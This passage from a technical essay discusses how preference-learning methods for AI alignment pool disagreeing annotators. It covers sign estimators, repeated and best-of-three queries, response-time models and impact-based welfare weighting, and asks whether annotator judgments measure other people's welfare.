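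Their sign estimator changes only the loss. Standard training rewards a model for predicting choice rates accurately, whereas the sign estimator counts how many answers the scores put in the right order. This works if people's tastes are symmetric around the average, meaning that for each person who likes an option more than average by some amount, another likes it less by the same amount. The majority then always prefers the option with the higher average utility. If utilities are linear, the method also recovers the ratios between average gains, but not their unit.

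Symmetry fails in the cases at the start of this section. When 70% of people mildly favour an option and 30% strongly oppose it, the sign estimator follows the majority and gets the wrong answer, just as standard training does. The two methods always agree when there are only two options, but they differ when one set of weights has to fit many comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one chatbot reply to another across 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a linear utility to each simulated person and treated the average of these utilities as the truth. With 200,000 training comparisons, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the learned weights and the true average from 63° under standard training to 41°, and the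 share of pairs put in the wrong order from about 12% to 8%.

These figures suggest that pooling misorders about one pair in eight when people disagree in more ordinary ways than the worst-case bounds assume. But they come from a language model's guesses about people, and each person's utilities came from choice probabilities, so the "true" average again assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy.

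#### More questions for each person

Asking the same people more than once can recover information that pooling loses. Suppose the pooled answers split 50% between y and y′, as before, and people answer afresh each time. If everyone is indifferent, two answers from the same person match half the time. If 32.4% prefer y by 4 and the rest prefer y′ by 1, the two answers match 72% of the time, which shows that people have real and opposing preferences. This doesn't show which side cares more, because the match rate would also be 72% if 32.4% preferred y′ by 4 and the rest preferred y by 1. A third answer distinguishes the two cases. In the first, 32% of people would choose y all three times and 26% would choose y′ all three times, while in the second these percentages are reversed.

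Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, need fewer questions because they assume more. They represent each person as a vector of length 1 in the feature space, and the person's utility for an option depends on how far the option lies in that vector's direction. They also assume that people answer without noise and that researchers can ask about a difference in any direction. One comparison per person is then enough to find the option with the highest average utility.

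This is consistent with the impossibility result because everyone's arrow is assumed to have the same length. Suppose we ask each person random questions and, for each answer, draw an arrow towards the option they chose. Each person's answer arrows average out to a fixed fraction of that person's own arrow, so averaging over everyone gives the same fraction of the population's average arrow. If Ben's arrow were ten times as long, he would give the same answers and have the same influence. The method therefore assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall. If the options are spread evenly in all directions, this amounts to giving everyone's utilities the same variance.

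One comparison per person doesn't reveal how unequal the results are. Halpern and colleagues contrast an option that gives everyone 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian prefers the first. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the full distribution of preferences, as does one comparison per person if people answer only when their preference is strong enough.

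Another approach is to ask people to pick the best of three options. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that utilities across the population follow a joint normal distribution, in which people who like one option may also tend to like another. Pairwise choices can't reveal these correlations. For example, if all options have the same average utility, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are. The paper proves that best-of-three choices identify both the correlations and the average utilities.

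A normal distribution is symmetric, so a pairwise majority is enough to show which option has the higher average. It doesn't show the size of the average gain, because a 75% majority could mean a gain of 0.67 with a spread of 1, or of 6.7 with a spread of 10. Adding a third option and asking people to choose the best of the three determines how average gains compare across pairs, but not the overall unit or who is better off.

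#### Timing the answers

Response times, discussed earlier as a clue to the strength of a preference, can also help when answers are pooled. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the balance in favour of one reaches a threshold. Evidence builds up faster when the gap in utility is larger, so stronger preferences produce quicker answers.

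Response times would break the tie in the second population in the first table. On a time scale where an indifferent person takes 0.25 units on average, people who prefer y by 4 take 0.12 and people who prefer y′ by 1 take 0.23. The average over everyone who chooses y would be 0.16, compared with 0.23 for everyone who chooses y′, and this difference indicates that the support for y is stronger. Echenique and colleagues prove that one timed choice per person is enough to recover the average utility difference. With linear utilities and enough data, the distortion falls to 1.

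The proof requires everyone to have the same threshold. A cautious person with a high threshold answers slowly even when the gap is large, so the method would underestimate the gap. Slow reading would have a similar effect unless researchers subtracted reading time. The shared threshold has the same role as the shared β, and the earlier worry about spelling mistakes applies here too.

The researchers tried the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They averaged separate estimates for each person to get a target, then removed the names and compared how closely estimates with and without response times matched the target's direction. With 5,000 choices, cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, reached about 0.998 with response times and levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994 without them, a difference in error of about 3.6 versus 6.5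 degrees. Response times improved the estimate, but choices alone had already come close, and the target also came from choices, so the test can't show that either method measures welfare. According to Kaufmann, *ResponseRank*, discussed earlier, also recovered the sizes of utility differences better with response times than without. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that they improve predictions of people's preferences between images.

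#### Choosing the effects on people directly

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to choose a model's behaviour once each person has a utility function, obtained either by one of these methods or by a direct question such as what they would pay. They summarise the model by its impact, the average change it causes in each feature compared with choosing at random. If utilities are linear in the features, each person's welfare is a weighted sum of those changes.

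A scheduling model might add 0.5 parties a week and remove 0.2 free evenings. Each of the 60% of people who like both gains 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and each of the 40% who dislike parties loses 0.5. The average change is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.02, so the model does slight harm on average. Total welfare is then a simple function of the model's impact, and a planner can maximise it while also requiring, for example, that nobody loses more than a set amount.

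This method loses no welfare to pooling because it doesn't pool people's comparisons. But the planner has to supply a welfare weight for each person. If the planner halved the weight of those who dislike parties, the weighted total would change from slightly negative to positive. The method makes these weights explicit but provides no evidence for them. Using the strength of people's preferences also gives them a reason to exaggerate. One way Wojtowicz and colleagues prevent this is to count only which option each person favours on each question, which again discards how strong the preferences are.

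### From annotators' preferences to other people's welfare

In this research, the annotators state their own preferences, and their own average utility is what counts. The same is true of a welfare estimator if people rank situations for themselves. Pooling their answers can then hide strong minority interests, just as it does with chatbot replies.

The ETHICS workers were judging a typical person's situation, so their disagreements were differences of opinion about that person's welfare. Suppose a third of annotators think a patient would be much better off at home, and two thirds think the patient would be slightly better off in hospital. Both groups are judging the same patient, so at most one is right about the size of the difference, and the stronger opinion needn't deserve more weight. The average of their opinions isn't an average of anybody's welfare. Halpern and colleagues criticise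 developers for treating conflicting values as noise around a single truth, but here there may be a single truth. If the annotators err independently and are right more often than not, a large majority is good evidence about which situation is better.

Some of the disagreement may instead come from annotators picturing different patients, such as one with a family at home and one who lives alone. The pooled score then depends on the share of annotators who picture each kind of patient, which may be very different from the share among real patients.

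The Borda result and the reversal of unanimous preferences hold in either case, because they depend only on the answers and the fitting procedure. Filtering out disagreement, as in the ETHICS dataset, weakens both effects, but it discards the contested cases, where policymakers are most likely to need help.

The distortion bounds are the results least applicable to adding welfare scores across people. They concern picking one option for a whole population, and a method can do that well with scores that only get the order right. Adding the scores of people in different situations also requires the gaps between scores to be accurate, and none of the bounds limits the error in such a sum.

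The remedies that question each person more closely still measure the person who answers. Repeated or timed comparisons could show how much annotators' opinions vary and how firmly they hold them. To learn how much patients differ in what they gain from going home, researchers would have to ask the patients.
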